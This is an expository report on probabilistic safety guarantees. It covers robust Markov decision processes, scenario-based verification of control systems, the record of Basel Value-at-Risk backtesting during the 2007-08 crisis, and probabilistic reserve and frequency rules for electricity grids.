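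Real uncertainties are often linked. Suppose the chance of a shortage is p in each windy hour and 0.4% − p in each calm one, where p is between 0.1% and 0.3%. Over 50 windy and 50 calm hours, the total risk is about 18.1% for every possible p, because a higher risk in one kind of hour comes with a lower risk in the other. A rectangular model lets the two risks vary independently within their ranges, so both can be 0.3% at once, which gives a worst case of 25.95%.

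According to *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics* (2026), dropping rectangularity, so that the transition probabilities stay linked, makes the results less conservative but the problems harder. *Robust Markov Decision Processes: An Introduction Using Convex Optimization and Game Theory* (Grand-Clément, 2026) shows that even calculating the worst case of one fixed policy is NP-hard in general. In the proof, the opponent moves through a network and tries to stay away from its starting point for as long as possible. Linked constraints on the transition probabilities force it to return, on average, after at most as many steps as there are points in the network. It can reach that limit only if some route visits every point exactly once before returning, and deciding whether such a route exists is known to be NP-hard.

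Grand-Clément also shows that the step-by-step equation gives the right answer for every possible reward only if the set is rectangular, apart from members that never affect a worst case. Some researchers have tried weaker conditions, such as letting a few shared factors drive all the transitions. That approach keeps the problem tractable when rewards don't depend on the next state. When they do, evaluating a policy is NP-hard even with a single factor, according to a proof found by ChatGPT and included in Grand-Clément's notes.

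Dropping rectangularity or convexity can also give policies with memory an advantage over those without. In one of Grand-Clément's examples, one action leads to a good outcome and another to a bad one, but the planner doesn't know which is which. A policy without memory can do no better than choose at random every time, so it is right half the time. A policy with memory can choose at random once, see the result, and choose correctly from then on.

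The conservative guarantee also covers probabilities that change during a run. Suilen and colleagues report that when the opponent can choose separately for every state and action, the guaranteed value is the same whether it must keep its choices for the whole run or can change them at every step. The battery guarantee of 90.1% therefore still holds if the probabilities drift from hour to hour within their intervals.

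### Building the intervals from samples

As with ambiguity sets, the guarantee is only as trustworthy as the claim that the intervals contain the true probabilities. If they do so with confidence 1 − β, the policy's worst-case value is a valid bound with the same confidence. *Robust Control for Dynamical Systems With Non-Gaussian Noise via Formal Abstractions* (Badings, Romao and colleagues, 2023) uses the scenario approach to construct such intervals for systems that face noise of unknown distribution. Alessandro Abate co-wrote both this paper and the later *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*.

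The method divides the machine's possible positions and velocities into regions, each of which becomes a state of a Markov decision process. An action means steering towards the centre of some region, and it is available only where the controls are strong enough to get there from every point of the current region. The machine then lands at that centre plus noise, so the same N noise samples can be used for every action. For each action, the method shifts the samples to the target centre and counts how many fall in each region. Scenario theory with discarded samples turns each count into an interval for the transition probability. The program PRISM then finds the policy with the best worst case over these intervals. If the guarantee is too weak, the designer draws more samples, which narrows the intervals.

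Their largest test is a satellite that has to dock with another while avoiding a third. It has six dimensions, which they divide into 158,125 regions, and the resulting model has about 339 million transitions. Many of these share an interval, but about 6.4 million distinct intervals remain. To be 95% confident in all of them at once, Badings and colleagues use Boole's inequality and set β for each at 7.86 × 10⁻⁹. With 3,200 noise samples, they obtained a guaranteed success probability of 56%. In simulations the satellite succeeded 74% of the time. (They made the noise strong on purpose.)

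The 56% comes from a version of the method that saves memory by merging states with similar prospects into groups, and the paper gives a different confidence formula for that version. With the same β and 100 groups, which the paper describes as a typical choice, that formula would give almost no confidence instead of 95%. But the formula may understate the confidence. If the merged intervals are sums of the original ones, as the paper describes, they are correct whenever the originals are, and the 95% still applies.

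The method handles rare events less well. When no sample lands in a region, it assigns zero probability to a transition there, although the paper's own theorem would give an upper limit of about 0.85% at these settings. An outcome with a probability of 0.1% has a 4% chance of never appearing in 3,200 samples.

A second test shows the value of the intervals by comparing the interval model with one that treated the observed frequencies as exact. A drone had to reach a target through turbulence. In 10,000 simulated flights, the controllers from the exact-frequency model succeeded less often than predicted. Those from the interval model succeeded at least as often as predicted, and with 3,200 samples or more the predicted rate reached the required 75%. However, the theorem doesn't guarantee this result, though the simulations support it, because β was 1% for each interval separately, which is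 too large to give any overall confidence across so many intervals.

The method requires exactly known linear dynamics and independent noise from a fixed distribution. Badings and colleagues leave open how much of the guarantee would still hold if that distribution changed by a limited amount. The number of regions also grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

### Sampling whole models

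Interval models are rectangular, so they assume that the wind over one part of a valley is unrelated to the wind over the next. Cubuktepe, Jansen and colleagues (2019), in *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain MDPs*, call this assumption unrealistic for a drone delivery and avoid it by sampling scenarios, each a complete day's weather. A scenario fixes all the transition probabilities together, which preserves the links between them. For each sampled day, a standard program checks whether some policy would complete the mission with the required probability.

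The method bounds the fraction of days on which the drone can do its job. If the drone can do its job on all 1,375 independently sampled days, the calculation used for the reserve problem shows that it can do so on at least 99% of days, with β at one in a million. The number of samples needed doesn't depend on the size of the model. *Scenario-Based Verification of Uncertain Parametric MDPs* (Badings, Cubuktepe and colleagues, 2021) corrected an error in the original bounds and tested the method on a drone problem with 900 random parameters. Several thousand samples were enough for tight bounds across the paper's benchmarks.

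This guarantee means something different from the satellite's, because it assumes that the operator observes the weather before take-off and can choose a new policy for each day. It does not provide one policy that works in all conditions. It also involves two separate risk levels, since a drone might be able to meet its requirement on 99% of days when the requirement is only a 90% chance of success per flight.

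### Planning again at every step

Engineers often use *model predictive control* rather than solve the whole sequence in advance. The controller plans a fixed number of steps ahead, carries out only the first, measures the new state and plans again. The stochastic version puts chance constraints on the planned states. The 2026 paper *Scenario-based Data-Enabled Predictive Control* presents a method of this kind.

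Replanning matters because errors accumulate. If the battery's hourly energy errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 100 MWh, their sum after k hours has a standard deviation of 100√k MWh. At ε = 1%, a plan fixed at midnight needs a margin of 233 MWh one hour ahead but 1,140 MWh 24 hours ahead. An operator who can adjust the plan every hour needs a smaller margin. In a spacecraft docking test, Badings and colleagues found that controllers that respond to the current state stayed closer to the intended path than controllers that fix all their actions at the start.

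But each new plan comes with a new risk allowance. Suppose every plan limits the chance of any shortage in the next 24 hours to 1%, and every plan concentrates that risk in its first hour. The operator carries out the first hour of 24 plans each day, so the risk for the day is 21.4%, even though every plan met the limit. A designer who wants a limit for the whole day has to track the risk already taken or calculate the risk of the complete policy, as value iteration does.

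The controller may also reach a state from which no plan satisfies the constraint. With bell-curve noise, this is always possible, because a large enough error can drain any battery. Designers therefore need a fallback action, and the guarantee has to cover what happens while the fallback is in use.

### Policies learned by trial and error

Reinforcement learning finds a policy by trial and error, often in a simulator whose transition probabilities differ from the real ones. Distributionally robust reinforcement learning puts an ambiguity set around the simulator's probabilities and trains the policy for the worst probabilities in that set, using the same max–min step as robust value iteration.

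One can also consider a set of distributions over the transition probabilities themselves. Grand-Clément shows that, for convex sets that are rectangular across states, the problem reduces to an ordinary robust MDP if the probabilities are drawn afresh at every step, because only their average matters. If they are drawn once and stay fixed, the problem is intractable in general, even with one known distribution over two possible models.

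Small simulator errors can greatly weaken a guarantee that covers many steps. Suppose a policy never fails in simulation, but each real transition distribution may differ from the simulated one by a total variation distance of up to 1%. In the worst case, the policy then has a 1% chance of failing at every step, so its guaranteed chance of surviving 100 steps is only 0.99¹⁰⁰, or 37%. Guaranteeing 99% would require reducing the distance to 0.01%. Establishing a failure limit that low from real trials, at a β of one in a million, would take about 138,000 failure-free trials of each action in each state.

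A policy for a robot or a vehicle faces too many states for that. Training methods for such policies vary the simulator's physics at random or add adversarial disturbances. Badings and colleagues observe that these methods have made learned controllers more robust in experiments, but formal guarantees are rarely possible.

### When the decision changes the uncertainty

An MDP lets actions affect what happens next, but only in ways the modeller has described. The single-hour reserve problem included no such effect, so its guarantee can fail if one exists. Suppose power producers schedule less cautiously when they know the operator holds more reserve. At the current reserve of 233 MW, the shortfall has a standard deviation of 100 MW, and each additional megawatt of reserve raises that standard deviation by 0.1 MW.

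The operator now wants to cut the risk level from 1% to 0.1%. Based on the existing records, the operator would estimate that this takes 309 MW of reserve. But once the operator buys that much, the standard deviation rises to 107.6 MW and the violation probability is 0.2%, twice the new limit. Collecting more records under the old arrangement would lead to the same wrong estimate, because they all come from hours with 233 MW of reserve.

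Uncertainty is *decision-dependent* when the decision x changes the distribution P_x of the uncertain quantity ξ. The violation probability is then P_x(f(x, ξ) > 0), and a robust version uses an ambiguity set that also changes with x. A world model in guaranteed-safe AI would need to include this effect of x on the distribution too.

An operator who knows the response can solve r ≥ 3.09 × (100 + 0.1 × (r − 233)) for the reserve r, which gives a minimum of 343 MW. An operator who doesn't know it could buy 309 MW, collect new records, recalculate, and repeat. The purchases would approach 343 MW, but the operator would exceed the 0.1% limit along the way. If each extra megawatt raised the standard deviation by more than about 0.32 MW, the required reserve would always exceed the purchased one. The operator can't tell from the old records which of these two situations applies.

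## Value-at-Risk in bank regulation and its record in 2008

Since the late 1990s, bank regulators have used Value-at-Risk (VaR), the loss level exceeded with probability ε, to set how much capital large banks hold against trading losses. Each bank calculates its own VaR and checks every trading day whether its loss exceeded it. These checks have produced one of the longest records of a probabilistic limit in use, including during a severe distribution shift, the financial crisis that began in mid-2007.

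### From a quantile to a capital requirement

The rule comes from the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision (then spelled Basle), a group of central banks and supervisors. The Committee already had an international agreement on bank capital, the money from shareholders and certain lenders that absorbs a bank's losses. In January 1996 it extended the agreement to *market risk*, the risk of losses from changes in market prices. Member countries were to apply the extension by the end of 1997, and the OCC (1996), which supervises national banks in the United States, set a deadline of 1 January 1998.

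A bank could use either a standard formula or its own model. The Basle Committee's *Overview of the Amendment to the Capital Accord to Incorporate Market Risks* (1996) gives the conditions for using a model. The bank must calculate VaR daily, for losses over ten trading days, with ε at 1% and at least one year of market data. Its capital must then be at least the higher of

- the previous day's VaR, and
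- three times the average VaR of the past 60 business days.

Suppose a bank's daily trading results follow a bell curve with mean 0 and a standard deviation of $10 million. The one-day VaR is $23.3 million. If the days are independent, the standard deviation over ten days is √10 times as large, so the ten-day VaR is $73.6 million. If the VaR stays constant, the bank needs at least $221 million of capital.

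Many banks objected to the factor of three, and some argued that their models were precise enough to need no factor. The Committee kept it, partly to cushion losses that build up over a long period and partly because it distrusted the models. It pointed out that market movements often have fatter tails than a bell curve and that volatilities and correlations can change abruptly. Models also miss exceptional events and trades made within the day, and rely on simplified ways of valuing complex positions.

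Under the bell curve, the chance of a ten-day loss greater than three times VaR is about 1 in 700 billion, so the factor makes sense only as protection against a wrong model. It happens to be close to what a simple ambiguity set would require. If the ten-day result can have any distribution that is symmetric about zero and has the same standard deviation, Chebyshev's inequality gives a 1% limit of 7.07 standard deviations, which is 3.04 times the bell-curve figure of 2.33. But this covers only mistakes about the distribution's shape, and the margin is no longer enough if the standard deviation doubles.

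Despite the factor, banks had good reason to prefer their own models. In December 1996 the Basle Committee (1996) reported estimates, based on the portfolios of several major banks, that the model approach generally led to a lower capital requirement than the standard formula. The Committee regarded the saving as an incentive to develop good models.

### Counting exceptions

A lower VaR means less capital, which might tempt a bank to choose a model that understates its risk. The Basle Committee therefore added a *backtest*, set out in its *Supervisory Framework for the Use of "Backtesting"* (1996). Each quarter, the bank counts the *exceptions*, the days out of about the last 250 trading days on which its loss exceeded its VaR.

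The backtest uses a one-day VaR because a large bank's portfolio can change substantially within ten days, so it never directly tests the ten-day VaR that determines the capital requirement.

An accurate model produces 2.5 exceptions a year on average. A bank with up to four exceptions is in the *green zone* and faces no consequences. Five to nine put it in the *yellow zone*, where the factor of three normally rises by 0.4 to 0.85 unless the bank can show that its model is sound. Ten or more put it in the *red zone*, where the factor rises to four almost automatically and the bank must start improving its model. If the model has severe problems, the supervisor can consider forbidding its use.

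The Committee based the increases on a rough calculation. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest that the bank's VaR has a violation probability of 2% instead of 1%. Under a normal distribution, the 99th percentile is about 1.14 times the 98th, so raising the factor from 3 to 3.4 corrects for this. The Committee also considered fat tails.

The Committee published the probability of each number of exceptions for models of different quality, assuming that exceptions are independent. Its figures imply the following chances of a model landing in each zone, which show how well the backtest can tell a good model from a bad one.

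| True violation probability | Average exceptions in 250 days | Green | Yellow | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 2% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 3% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 4% | 10 | 2.7% | 42.8% | 54.5% |
| 5% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while one that fails twice as often as it should stays there about 44% of the time. A model with a violation probability of 3% still has about a one-in-eight chance of staying in the green zone. If losses follow a bell curve, that model's VaR is only 1.88 standard deviations, so the bank would hold about a fifth less capital than it should.

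No choice of thresholds would solve this problem, because 250 days contain too few exceptions. To tell a violation probability of 1% from one of 2%, with a 5% chance of error in each direction, a supervisor would need about 1,500 trading days, or six years. The bank would probably change its model and its business in that time. The Committee acknowledged that the test had limited power, but preferred it to relying on judgement alone.

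The count also doesn't reflect the size of each exception, although the Committee told supervisors to treat very large ones as more worrying. The test sets no minimum number of exceptions, so a bank that reports none for many years stays in the green zone, even though its VaR is almost certainly too high.

### What happened in 2007 and 2008

UBS, a large Swiss bank, had 16 exceptions at the 99% level in the third quarter of 2007, according to *VAR exceptions reflect volatile season* (2007), a report in the financial trade press. An accurate model would average 0.6 per quarter. Credit Suisse had seven in the same quarter, after two in the first half of the year.

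Several US investment banks reported VaR at the 95% level, at which about three exceptions a quarter are normal. Lehman Brothers had three and Goldman Sachs five. Bear Stearns had ten, and an accurate model would have ten or more in only about 0.1% of quarters. Merrill Lynch admitted that its VaR had significantly underestimated its losses.

The exceptions at UBS were its first since 1998. An accurate model would have produced about 21 in the intervening years, and the chance of it producing none is less than one in a billion. UBS's VaR was therefore too high for its ordinary trading results long before it became too low, and the backtest did not penalize overestimates.

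Other banks showed the same pattern. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2014) uses quarterly exception counts from 15 large commercial banks in the United States, Canada and Europe. At the 99% level, a bank should have about 0.63 exceptions a quarter. The banks averaged 0.08 from 2002 to 2006, 1.64 from 2007 to 2009, and 0.18 from 2010 to 2012. The average over the whole period was 0.62, almost exactly the expected rate.

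The number of exceptions varied widely between banks. UBS's average implies at least 73 over 28 quarters, when about 18 would be normal. This is a minimum because the data cap the highest quarterly counts at 13. Deutsche Bank had about 48 over 32 quarters, when 20 would be normal. ING had none in the 13 quarters for which the study has data.

Quarterly counts do not show how VaR moved from day to day. *An Evaluation of Bank VaR Measures for Market Risk* (O'Brien and Szerszen, 2014) uses daily figures that five large US banks gave the Federal Reserve. It compares the period before June 2007, which began in the early 2000s for most of the banks, with the crisis that followed.

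They also calculated a simpler VaR for each bank, using nothing but its past daily profits and losses. It relies on a model called GARCH, which updates its estimate of volatility every day:

σ²(today) = b₀ + b₁ · σ²(yesterday) + b₂ · (yesterday's surprise)².

Here σ is the estimated standard deviation, and the surprise is the gap between the actual and expected results. A large loss or gain raises the next day's σ, and the effect then fades. In the basic version, VaR is 2.33 times σ, minus the expected profit. O'Brien and Szerszen re-estimated the constants b₀, b₁ and b₂ from the latest two years of data. The table gives the share of days on which losses exceeded each VaR; the target is 1%.

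| Bank | Bank's own VaR, before | GARCH, before | Bank's own VaR, crisis | GARCH, crisis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4% | 1.0% | 4.0% | 3.3% |
| 2 | 0% | 1.1% | 10.0% | 3.4% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.1% |
| 4 | 0% | 0.7% | 5.1% | 2.4% |
| 5 | – | – | 2.7% | 3.1% |

The fifth bank's earlier record was too short for the comparison. Over the two periods combined, the exception rates of four of the five banks did not differ significantly from 1%. A supervisor who looked only at the long-run average would have passed their models, although almost all the exceptions came during the crisis.

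GARCH was close to its target before the crisis and clearly better than the banks' own VaR at the two worst banks during it. Its exceptions also showed little clustering, which matters because several large losses in quick succession can use up a bank's capital before the bank can replace it. However, GARCH still had two to three times as many exceptions as it should have, and at the fifth bank it did slightly worse than the bank's own model. Versions that allowed for fat tails improved the results at some banks and worsened them at others.

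### Why the models failed

**Calm data.** Three of the five banks used *historical simulation*, which applies the market movements of each past day to the bank's current positions to produce a list of hypothetical profits and losses. The VaR is the loss exceeded on 1% of those days. This method resembles a scenario problem with discarded scenarios. It assumes nothing about the shape of the distribution, but it treats every day in the record as equally relevant to tomorrow.

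The banks calculated VaR from one to five years of past market data, about three on average, and added new data after an average delay of about a month. In mid-2007, most of the data therefore came from calm markets. The Committee had warned in 1996 that a short record from an unusually stable period could lead to a very low VaR, while a long record would make VaR slow to respond to change.

For example, suppose a bank's daily results are normally distributed, it estimates VaR from the latest 750 days, and the standard deviation of its results suddenly doubles. The probability of a violation jumps from 1% to 12%. Even if the bank adds new data every day, the probability is still about 8.5% after three months and 3% after a year. The bank would have about 16 exceptions in the first year, enough to put it in the red zone even if its data were accurate and its reporting honest.

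O'Brien and Szerszen found this kind of delay in the banks' figures. The size of daily profits and losses changed mostly from one day or week to the next, while VaR moved mainly over periods longer than a quarter. GARCH reacted faster, but it raised its volatility estimates too far after large one-day losses.

A model can also omit a risk or treat it as negligible, and even a perfect record of market prices will not correct this. In 1996 the Basle Committee noted that banks had given little evidence that their models captured the risks specific to individual debt securities, such as the risk that the issuer defaults. It therefore required extra capital for these risks.

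Much of UBS's loss came from mortgage-backed securities, which pay out from repayments on a pool of home loans, and from collateralised debt obligations, which repackage such securities. UBS had treated many of its highest-rated holdings as fully hedged, so they added nothing to its VaR, although some of the hedges covered only the first few percent of losses. *UBS report lists failures in risk management* describes the bank's own conclusion that its investment bank's dependence on VaR proved "inappropriate". In 2007, the teams trading these securities had asked for higher risk limits while UBS's own analysts were warning about the market. The Swiss regulator's investigation, SFBC (2008), also lists major risks that went unrecognised until the crisis was under way.

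This failure differs from the slow response to volatility. GARCH would have reflected the losses on such positions only after they appeared in the bank's results. Because it works from total profit and loss, managers also cannot use it to identify which positions are dangerous.

Some losses far exceeded VaR. At the second bank in the table, the worst exception exceeded VaR by about 38 times the bank's average VaR for the crisis period. At the fourth bank, the excess was about 26 times its average VaR. The backtest counted each of these days as one exception, regardless of the size of the loss.

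When volatility rises, a bank with a VaR limit may have to sell assets. If many banks sell at once, prices fall further, volatility rises again, and every bank's VaR goes up. The distribution of losses then depends on the banks' own decisions, just as the power shortfall depended on the operator's choice of reserve when producers responded to it.

Economists had described this mechanism before the crisis, and the banks' VaRs did move together, with correlations of 0.58 to 0.82 during the crisis, whereas some had been close to zero before it. But O'Brien and Szerszen doubt that this shows a strong feedback effect. In their data, the correlations arose because all the banks raised their VaRs slowly over several months, whereas in the theory VaRs respond quickly to the market. Their evidence doesn't rule out that banks sold for other reasons, such as a shortage of funding.

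### Under-reporting

A bank that reports a lower VaR can hold less capital immediately, and any penalty comes later. The penalty roughly cancels the saving when the understatement is small. For example, a bank that reports a VaR 20% below the true one, and whose results follow a bell curve, should expect about eight exceptions a year. That raises the factor from 3 to 3.75, which brings the bank's capital back to what it would have been with the true VaR.

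But the factor cannot rise above four. A bank that reports half of its true VaR would have about 30 exceptions a year, and even at a factor of four would need a third less capital than an honest bank. Only the supervisor's power to reject the model is left to deter it.

Begley and colleagues looked for signs that banks respond to this incentive. A bank that takes more risk should report a higher VaR, but if its reports are accurate, its chance of an exception on any day stays at 1%. Low equity (shareholders' capital) should therefore not predict more exceptions unless banks understate their VaR when capital is scarce.

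They used 424 quarterly observations from the 15 banks. To separate the effect of equity from other influences, they compared each bank with itself over time and removed effects common to all the banks in a given quarter. When a bank's equity, measured as the logarithm of equity's share of total assets, fell by one standard deviation, the bank had 1.32 more exceptions in the following quarter, about twice the overall average. In the last quarter of 2008, just after Lehman Brothers collapsed, the increase was 4.64.

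A second test uses the border between the green and yellow zones. A bank with three or fewer exceptions in the past three quarters can expect to stay green, so it has a reason to report cautiously. Once a bank has four or more, it can expect to be yellow and has less reason to avoid another. Banks with zero to three recent exceptions averaged 0.32 exceptions in the next quarter, and those with four to eight averaged 2.38. The link between low equity and exceptions was also stronger among the banks with four to eight.

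Some of this has an innocent explanation. A bank with several recent exceptions may have a model that adjusts too slowly to a volatile market, and will then have more exceptions without trying to deceive anyone. Large losses also reduce equity, so a bank whose model overlooks its mortgage positions could have low equity and frequent exceptions at the same time.

Begley and colleagues tried to rule out these explanations. When they controlled for exceptions in the previous quarter, the effect of equity fell to about 0.9 exceptions but remained statistically significant. The effect also persisted when they left out 2007 or controlled for each bank's exposure to mortgage-backed securities. When they moved the border to three, five or six exceptions, where the rules give no special incentive, the stronger effect of equity beyond the border disappeared.

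They also found a way that banks may have understated their risk. Banks' VaRs normally rose after a volatile year in the stock market, but they rose less when the bank had low equity. This would happen if such banks chose assumptions that gave less weight to recent volatility.

The results make deliberate under-reporting plausible, particularly at banks with very little equity. They do not prove intent, because outsiders cannot see why a modeller chose one volatility assumption over another. The main result also depends on giving extra weight to changes at low levels of equity. With the plain ratio of equity to assets, the effect was much smaller and not statistically significant.

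### What the 99% limit promised

Defenders of VaR can reply that it was never designed to estimate the probability that a bank fails, which also depends on the bank's loans, its funding and losses that build up over many months. A daily limit with ε at 1% permits two or three larger losses a year, of any size. UBS reported a net loss of CHF 20.9 billion for 2008, mainly from losses and writedowns on US real estate and other credit positions, which a one-day quantile could not have described.

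The 1996 documents support this defence. The Basle Committee wrote that no VaR model would be immune to sudden changes in market behaviour, because every model relies on the past. In ordinary markets, VaR more than covered the trading losses it was meant to cover. Even during the crisis, the VaRs of three of the five banks in O'Brien and Szerszen's study helped to predict how much the next day's results would vary. At most of the banks, VaR predicted this better than GARCH did, perhaps because a bank's own model uses the bank's current positions.

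The defence explains why VaR did not warn of losses in the billions, but not why exceptions occurred on 3% to 10% of days when the stated limit was 1%. That limit was only a claim about ordinary days, and exceptions exceeded it for months. Regulators had also based capital requirements on VaR, so errors in a measure of daily trading risk also affected the capital meant to protect against much larger losses.

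### Repairs to the rules

In 2009 the Basel Committee added a second figure, *stressed VaR*, which took effect at the end of 2011. The bank applies its model to its current positions but uses market data from a year of severe stress. The capital requirement includes both ordinary and stressed VaR, each multiplied by at least three. If the example bank's results had a standard deviation of $30 million in the stress year, stressed VaR would add $662 million to its original requirement of $221 million.

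Stressed VaR prevents several quiet years from pushing the whole capital requirement down. The rule works like an ambiguity set with two distributions, one recent and one from a crisis, except that it adds the two results instead of taking the worse one. It still assumes that the next crisis will resemble an earlier one, and it does not cover positions the model leaves out. The 2009 changes therefore also added a charge for defaults and downgrades, and took most repackaged debt out of the banks' own models.

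A larger reform, the Fundamental Review of the Trading Book, followed in 2016, and the Committee revised it in 2019. The reform replaces VaR in the capital calculation with *expected shortfall*, the banking term for CVaR, calculated over the worst 2.5% of cases using stressed data. If losses are normally distributed, this hardly changes the result, since expected shortfall at 97.5% is 2.34 standard deviations and VaR at 99% is 2.33.

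The two measures differ when the tail is heavy. In the earlier example, the power station's failure leaves VaR at 99% unchanged but raises expected shortfall at 97.5% from 234 to 300 MW. A bank can therefore no longer hide a rare, very large loss just beyond the quantile.

But expected shortfall is harder to estimate, because it depends on the few most extreme observations. O'Brien and Szerszen estimated it with several models for the same five banks. For one bank in the crisis, the average estimate ranged across models from 3.0 to 10.0 times the bank's typical daily variation. They looked more closely at a GARCH model that describes the tail separately. Its predictions were reasonably close before the crisis. During the crisis, on days when losses exceeded the model's VaR, the average loss was 20% to 83% larger than the expected shortfall it had predicted.

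Expected shortfall is also harder to backtest than VaR. A VaR backtest counts the days when losses exceeded VaR, but checking expected shortfall requires enough bad days to estimate the average of the worst losses, and a year contains only about six days in the worst 2.5%. The new rules therefore use expected shortfall to set capital and keep VaR for the backtest, and the Basel Committee's *Application guidance* (2019) carries the backtesting framework forward.

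The reform adds tests for each trading desk, the team responsible for one group of positions. A desk must stop using the bank's model if it has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level or more than 30 at the 97.5% level within a year. It must also show that its risk model produces profits and losses close to those from the system that values its positions, which can reveal risks missing from the model. Where market data are too sparse to support a model, the bank must hold extra capital. A floor based on the standard formulas limits how much a bank's own models can reduce its required capital.

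Adoption of the new market-risk requirements has been slow. The European Union has postponed them more than once, and in 2025 it moved the date to January 2027. The United Kingdom also chose January 2027 for most of its rules and planned to introduce those on banks' own models a year later. US regulators proposed their version in July 2023 but had not adopted it by the end of 2025.

The older VaR rules therefore still applied when markets fell sharply at the start of the Covid-19 pandemic in March 2020, and banks again had many exceptions. In April 2020 the European Central Bank temporarily reduced another part of the multiplier for the banks it supervised, to offset the increase these exceptions would have caused. It wanted banks to be able to keep trading in strained markets.

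The 1996 backtesting framework suggests that if a major market shift causes many exceptions in a short time, a supervisor might only require the bank to update its model quickly, instead of raising its capital requirement. A higher requirement in the middle of a crisis could force banks to sell assets and make the crisis worse. But if banks expect supervisors to waive the penalty whenever many of them fail the backtest together, they have less reason to prepare for such shifts.

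## Probabilistic guarantees in electricity-grid operation

The worst failures on an electricity grid come years or decades apart, so grid operators have much less evidence to defend their limits than bank supervisors, who can check for exceptions every trading day. Proponents of guaranteed-safe AI (GS AI) often name grids as a place to try it. In its 2024 call for applications, ARIA listed real-time power dispatch first among its examples and asked for fields with an existing baseline against which to measure new systems. The grid's baseline already includes several probabilistic rules.

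### Surviving the largest failure

Europe's alternating current runs at 50 cycles per second (50 Hz). When demand exceeds supply, generators slow down and the frequency falls. If it falls far enough, generators disconnect to avoid damage, which deepens the shortage and can black out the whole grid. Operators therefore hold *frequency containment reserve*, which responds within seconds, and slower *frequency restoration reserve*, which returns the frequency to 50 Hz.

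The traditional rule for containment reserve uses no explicit probabilities. The operator lists the failures the grid must survive, such as the loss of any one power station, and holds enough reserve for the worst of them. Continental Europe plans for a loss of 3,000 MW, the worst combination of outages it expects, according to the Italian regulator ARERA (2025).

In *Review of NESO's frequency containment provisions*, written for Ofgem, Great Britain's energy regulator, the power engineer Keith Bell (2026) describes the lists of events that reserve must cover as an approximate boundary between acceptable and unacceptable risks. He notes that operators usually assume the total risk from unlisted events is small, without calculating it. In the terms of scenario problems, the reserve has to work in every listed scenario, and the total probability of unlisted events is an unstated ε.

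### The European 99% rule

The European Union's System Operation Guideline (Official Journal of the European Union, 2017) is a regulation that sets an explicit ε for the slower reserve, which must cover imbalances at least 99% of the time, with separate requirements for shortages and surpluses. Operators calculate the required reserve from past imbalances, using a representative record that spans at least one full year (Svenska kraftnät, 2019). The older rule remains as a minimum, so the reserve must also cover the largest single failure.

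This is almost the same as the earlier reserve problem with ε at 1%, except that the guideline sets no confidence parameter. If the record contains 8,760 independent hours and the reserve covers exactly 99% of them, the true violation probability has about an even chance of exceeding 1%. The excess would usually be only about a tenth of a percentage point, so a β of one half does little harm while conditions stay the same. A shift in the distribution could do much more harm, and the guideline protects against that only by requiring the record to be representative.

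The guideline lets Continental operators size their containment reserve with a probabilistic method, designed so that the reserve falls short at most once in 20 years. The *Approval Paper of the Regulatory Authorities of the Continental Europe Synchronous Area* (2025), published by the Estonian regulator Konkurentsiamet, concerns the assumptions behind this method. These assumptions matter because experience can hardly test the result. Confirming with 95% confidence that the reserve falls short at most once in 20 years would take about 60 years without a failure.

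### Britain's published odds

Great Britain's electricity system operator, NESO, publishes its estimated probabilities for the risks it runs. According to NESO's *Management of frequency during extreme weather (week commencing 22 June)*, the frequency should stay between 49.2 and 50.5 Hz after a credible loss, such as the disconnection of one generator. At 48.8 Hz, automatic relays start to disconnect customers.

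In NESO's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025* (2025), the operator proposed to reduce the grid's minimum *inertia*, the energy stored in spinning machines. Inertia slows any change in frequency. Just after a sudden loss of power,

rate of fall (Hz per second) = 50 × power lost / (2 × inertia),

with power in gigawatts and inertia in gigavolt-ampere-seconds (GVA·s). NESO wants the frequency to fall by no more than 0.5 Hz per second after a loss of 1,800 MW, the largest single loss it expects in future. That takes 90 GVA·s. The failed unit would take about 12 GVA·s with it, so the grid needs 102 beforehand. The existing minimum was 120.

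NESO estimated that the change would save £96 million a year by letting it pay fewer gas plants to run just for their inertia. It recommended spending £3.2 million a year on another 200 MW of fast response, mostly from batteries. The table gives NESO's estimates at the lower inertia.

| Extra fast response | Extra cost per year | Fall to 49.2 Hz | Fall to 48.8 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | once in 7 years | once in 26 years |
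| 100 MW | £1.6m | once in 13 years | once in 29 years |
| 200 MW | £3.2m | once in 23 years | once in 30 years |
| 300 MW | £4.8m | once in 28 years | once in 31 years |
| 400 MW | £6.5m | once in 30 years | once in 32 years |

NESO chose 200 MW because each further purchase brings less benefit beyond that point. It therefore arrived at the risk level by comparing costs and risks, whereas a chance-constrained problem takes the risk level as an input. Bell points out that the method provides no way to judge which probabilities are acceptable.

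The extra response does little to prevent falls to 48.8 Hz, which happen only after a loss of at least 2,000 MW. The remaining danger comes mainly from *simultaneous events*, in which two large units fail at almost the same time. Holding enough response for all of these would cost an estimated £20 million a year and sometimes require 3,000 MW, more than the market could supply. NESO therefore covers every failure of a single unit but leaves some simultaneous events uncovered.

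NESO's estimate of how often simultaneous events occur is fragile. A year earlier, it had estimated that, without extra response, frequency would fall to 49.2 Hz once in 27 years. It then reviewed simultaneous events from 2019 to 2024 and raised its estimate for the larger ones from once in 20 years to once in 1.3 years. This raised the estimated risk of a fall to 49.2 Hz to once in 7.3 years, although the grid itself was no less secure.

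A rate of once in 1.3 years corresponds to four or five events in six years. If there were five, a standard 95% confidence interval for the true rate would run from about once in 3.7 years to twice a year. NESO's table of remaining risks gives odds to two decimal places but no confidence parameter.

Ofgem asked Bell whether the figure of once in 23 years was realistic. He found it impossible to tell from what NESO had published, but he did not conclude that the lower inertia would be excessively risky. Ofgem rejected the proposal in December 2025 and asked for better evidence. It approved the policy in May 2026, after NESO agreed to trial the lower inertia for at least ten weeks instead of five (Ofgem, *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2025 Authority Decision*, 2026).

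NESO defended the method by reporting that simulated frequencies closely matched those recorded after real failures. This supports the model of what happens after a failure, but is little help in estimating how often two failures coincide. The next full report is due by April 2027, under Ofgem's *Frequency Risk and Control Report 2026 Authority Decision* (2026).

### The outage of August 2019

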